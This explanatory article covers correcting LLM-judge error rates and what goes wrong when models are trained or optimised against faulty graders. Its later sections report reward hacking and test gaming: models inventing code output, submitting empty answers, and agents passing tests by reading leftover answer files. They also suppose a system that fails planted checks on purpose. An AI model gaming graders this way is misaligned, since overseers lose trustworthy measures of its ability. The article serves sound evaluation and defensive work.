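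Evaluators who mark by hand can use a model's stated confidence to decide how to sample answers. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, then simulated marking a random sample from each group. This can work even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, as long as the groups differ in how often their answers are right. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in one or two large groups, which then received too few labels.

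## When does a correction stop being valid?

A correction relies on error rates measured earlier, usually on other outputs. It stays valid only while the grader makes errors at the same rates on the outputs it marks now. Those rates can change when the evaluator switches to a new system, new tasks or a different judge, or when developers train a system to score well with the grader. In all these cases the formula still produces a success rate and an interval, which can look as precise as before.

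### Using one system's error rates for another

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves the expense of collecting new human labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this reuse with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered 717 biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer.

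Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration, then measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used those rates to correct both models' scores. This imitated the situation of a developer who has labels for an existing system but not for its challenger.

| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
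| Judge's raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that looks decisive. The raw scores already had it behind. When both systems share the same error rates, the formula subtracts the same constant from both pass rates and divides both by J. The corrected gap is therefore the raw gap divided by J, here −12.7/0.382, or about −33 points. Dividing by a positive J makes the gap larger but never changes its direction.

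The judge's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and only 0.094 on Gemma 3's. Its specificity was similar for both (0.395 and 0.348), but it passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the lower rate probably comes from the answers. The answer key records only whether the final letter was right, while the judge had to assess the reasoning, so some of these "false rejections" may be right answers that the judge correctly rejected for poor reasoning.

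Fiedler derives how far a borrowed correction moves a system's score. If *t* is the new system's true success rate, and each difference is the new system's rate minus the old one's, then

bias = [*t* × difference in sensitivity − (1 − *t*) × difference in specificity] / J

J is the value for the old system. For Gemma, the formula gives a bias of [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)]/0.382, or about −0.46. That puts Gemma's corrected accuracy at about 31% instead of 77%, and sampling error accounts for the rest of the drop to 24%. If J had been 0.8, the same differences in the judge's behaviour would have caused a bias of −0.22.

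The bias grows as 1/J because the correction divides the whole difference in raw scores by J. This restores the real differences that a weak judge shrinks. But Gemma's raw score was also low because the judge rejected more of its correct answers, and dividing by J enlarges that part of the difference too, even though it was never shrunk.

Changing the formula doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with another system's labels can give an unbiased estimate only if λ, the weight on the judge's verdicts, is 1/J, which makes it equivalent to Rogan–Gladen. With labels for the system under test, PPI++ can rely on the human verdicts instead, which is why it got the direction right in the biology test. It still overstated Gemma's lead, probably because the questions in the calibration third happened to favour Gemma.

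Laboratory scientists would call the biology result a failure of commutability. Qwen's answers served as the reference material, and the judge responded to them differently than to Gemma's. Since commutability depends on the methods, as Linsinger and colleagues stress, labelled outputs that suit one judge may not suit another.

A statistical test can miss a difference in J that is large enough to make a shared correction misleading. On the maths questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.119 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, but the interval for that difference included zero. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

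A correct comparison doesn't show that the judge is accurate. On law questions, the raw scores from Mistral Large, the judge, gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But the judge had overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, so the errors cancelled.

### Stronger systems and harder tasks

A judge's error rates can also change because the new outputs are harder to mark. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the fall in specificity that Gupta and Joshi cite. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, specificity was 0.68 on maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

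Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. This compared different models, so it doesn't show how a judge's errors change as one model improves. But a developer who replaces an old system with a better one makes a similar switch between models.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both systems, but its specificity falls from 0.68 on the old system to 0.17 on the new one. If the new system is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.4, or 90% of its answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.902 + 0.68 − 1)/0.63, or 92%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected score. The new error rates would give 60%, but the divisor, J, would be only 0.12, so any sampling error in the pass rate would grow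 more than eightfold.

Harder problems mainly affect sensitivity, because judges without a reference answer often rely on their own solutions. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's solution in 39.1% of the false rejections they examined on hard problems. A new benchmark can therefore invalidate a correction even if the system and the judge stay the same. Rule-based checks can have a similar problem, since the recall of maths checkers fell on stronger models' answers.

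Using a more capable judge may not help much. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the answering model became stronger, because both judges missed more errors. These are old models, and a judge from late 2026 would catch many of the mistakes they missed, but it may have the same difficulty with answering models of its own generation.

### Replacing a judge

Developers replace judges when a provider retires a version or releases a better one. Laboratories likewise have to replace a batch of reference material when it runs out. Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* that producers can't assume a new batch will behave like the old one, even if they made both the same way.

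The recommended procedure is to measure the old and new batches alternately with every relevant method, preferably in a single run. The producer then compares how far the methods disagree on the new batch with how far they disagree on the old one. The new batch passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in disagreement lies within a limit fixed in advance. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

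A stricter limit requires more measurements. If a method's random variation is half the limit, 12 measurements of each batch give a 90% chance of recognising an equivalent batch. If the variation equals the limit, the same chance requires 44 measurements of each.

The old batch may have deteriorated in storage, so Deprez and colleagues also include at least three samples based on patients' blood or other specimens. They warn against comparing each batch only with the one before it. If each new batch may differ from the previous one by up to 2 points, five replacements could produce a 10-point error that no single comparison would reveal. The producer should keep enough of the original batch to include it in every comparison.

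An evaluator who collects new calibration outputs is in much the same position as a producer with a new batch. A new judge is a bigger change because it replaces the measuring method, and Deprez and colleagues require a full study when methods have changed substantially. For an AI evaluator, that study can take little work. Fiedler points out that an evaluator can measure the new judge's error rates without new human labels by running it on the old labelled outputs, provided those outputs still resemble the ones it will mark.

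Two judges with different error rates can have the same pass rate on one system, so comparing pass rates is not enough to show that replacing the judge is harmless. Suppose the old judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the new one has 0.8 and 0.6. Both pass 60% of the outputs from a system that is right half the time. On a system that is right 90% of the time, the old judge passes 84% and the new one 76%.

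### Training against the grader

Unlike a blood sample, an AI system can change to suit the test. In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader has a fault, the model may learn to exploit it.

Common training methods compare each verdict with the average for the same question. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the first is correct. A perfect grader gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If a grader wrongly passes the second answer too, the average rises to 0.5, so the first two answers both get +0.5 and training encourages them equally.

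The effect depends on whether the error follows a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on some other property, such as the answer's format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the model can produce the property often enough for training to reinforce it.

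When errors are random, the average difference between the verdicts on good and bad answers is J. A positive J below 1 weakens the training signal without reversing it, so the model still improves, only more slowly.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions. The model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a different model collapsed with only 30% reversed. Random errors can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed time or keeps the model close to its starting point.

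Egashira and colleagues planted different errors in a grader for arithmetic problems, where they could always check the true answer. Their two models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect grader.

| Planted error | Typical effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false verdicts | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
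| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything naming a certain programming language | Collapses almost to zero |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

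Improvement stops when the grader accepts everything. In the example with four answers, if all four pass, the average is 1, so every answer gets 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. The grader that accepted roughly right answers was accepting nearly all of the model's answers by about step 50 of 500.

The two word-based errors had different effects because each word brought a different behaviour with it. A polite opening did no harm to the calculation after it. When the grader rewarded the name of the programming language, the model began to write code and invent its output instead of calculating. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the grader rewarded the polite opening and 0.6% when it rewarded the language's name, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

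Egashira and colleagues measure this relationship by averaging the true advantage of all the answers that contain a pattern:

C(pattern) = (1/*n*) Σ *A**ᵢ

*A**ᵢ is how much better answer *i* is than the average answer to the same question, judged by the true verdicts, and *n* is the number of answers with the pattern. A negative C means the pattern tends to appear in worse answers. Frequent patterns with a negative C led to collapse, while frequent patterns with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative C mostly disappeared during training.

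Neither the initial error rate nor J predicts which will happen. When the researchers halved the range of roughly right answers the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct value, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start. But the models ended up worse, probably because training pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

### The more accurate verifier that failed

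Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure without planting any errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with several graders. One grader used only rules. Two others combined rules with a small model. The first used an ordinary version of that model, and the second used a version with extra training in checking answers.

On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the extra training raised the small model's average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. On these figures alone, the trained version looked like the better grader.

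| Grader used in training | Best average score on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Hybrid with the ordinary model | 57.3 |
| Hybrid with the specially trained model | 55.6 |

At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training questions, without using its marks in the training. In the run with the specially trained verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps, while the scores GPT-4o gave fell steeply towards the end. Most of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepted contained no mathematics. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse that followed.

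Accuracy didn't cause the failure, since another verifier, xVerify-3B, was even more accurate on the fixed answers (precision 0.90, recall 0.78), and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout training. xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly instead of reasoning first. The ordinary model that did well in the first hybrid was also easy to fool when the researchers tested it with meaningless answers. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this, so a stronger one might.

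Whether training against a judge succeeds also depends partly on luck. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

Some false acceptances are fairly harmless. In another cited study, weak software tests raised a model's training score by 8.4 points but barely changed its accuracy on separate tests. The number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests.

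### Errors in an automated improvement loop

A system can exploit a grader without any change to the model. Wahi developed PROCTOR after several failures in automated loops that rewrote instructions and kept the best-scoring version. PROCTOR's fixed checks override a model judge's approval.

An early prototype tested rewrites of a judge's instructions for rating software from 1 to 5, looking for the version that best matched reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the evaluation program silently entered a 3 for every quality. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version. A person discovered the fault later.

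In another case, agents reviewing contracts appeared to pass all 47 test cases, but they had found the expected answers in files left over from earlier runs. With the same instructions but no access to those files, they passed 68.1%. The grader may have judged every output correctly, since each one matched the expected answer. The score was still a poor measure of the agents' ability to review contracts, and no estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity would have corrected it.

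Two other cases show how an optimiser can turn a small fault into a worse product. In the first, a data error had labelled some contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable, so the optimiser removed correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. In the second, the optimiser learned to fill explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

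These are one developer's reports about small test suites, mostly from single runs with one family of models. They show that such failures happen in working systems, but not how common they are.

### Checking that the error rates still apply

The first check needs no new labels. If a judge's error rates still hold, its pass rate must lie between 1 minus its specificity and its sensitivity, apart from sampling error. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 should pass between 30% and 90% of any system's outputs. If it passes 100%, the corrected success rate is 117%, which is impossible, so the evaluator knows that something has changed. A pass rate inside the range is only weak evidence that the error rates still hold. For example, Gemma's raw score of 69.9% was well within the range of 60.5% to 98.8% implied by Qwen's error rates.

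Fiedler recommends reporting each system's sensitivity, specificity and J, along with the difference in J and its interval. A narrow interval requires many labels. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs from each of two systems, and the error rates above, the interval for the difference in J is about ±0.15. A drop of 0.15 in sensitivity could therefore go unnoticed, and it would shift the corrected score of a system that succeeds 75% of the time by 19 points. An evaluator with labels for both systems should usually estimate each system's score from its own labels instead of using the labels to justify a shared correction.

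One calibration at the start of training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end. In one medical study they cite, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

The labels should also be new to the judge's developers, because a judge looks more accurate than it is when tested on labels used to improve it. Wahi's team adjusted a judge until it exactly matched 80% of the ratings for 15 software directories, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

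A held-out grader, whose verdicts don't influence training, can reveal exploitation, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues. The warning sign is a training score that rises while the held-out score stalls or falls. Held-out test cases, which PROCTOR keeps out of optimisation, can instead reveal instructions that work only on familiar examples. But if the same judge marks both the held-out cases and those used for optimisation, instructions that exploit the judge's weaknesses can raise both scores.

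The held-out grader can share the training grader's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that was supposed to check it. Some of the held-out verdicts should therefore come from people, or from a program that checks the target directly.

Developers can also use such a trusted grader during training. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth step, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

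An easier way to get a warning is to plant cases that no honest system can pass. Wahi discovered this by accident. One of the 47 contract cases expected the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so a perfect score meant that the agents had seen the answers. PROCTOR now includes such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score before accepting it.

A single planted case is unreliable if the judge is lenient. A judge that passes 30% of bad outputs would pass an honest system on that case about 30% of the time. If the judge's mistakes on different cases are independent, the chance that an honest system passes all five planted cases is about 0.2%. The evaluator should leave planted cases out of the reported success rate. Planted cases can't detect a system that cheats selectively and fails them on purpose, though Wahi has not seen one do so.
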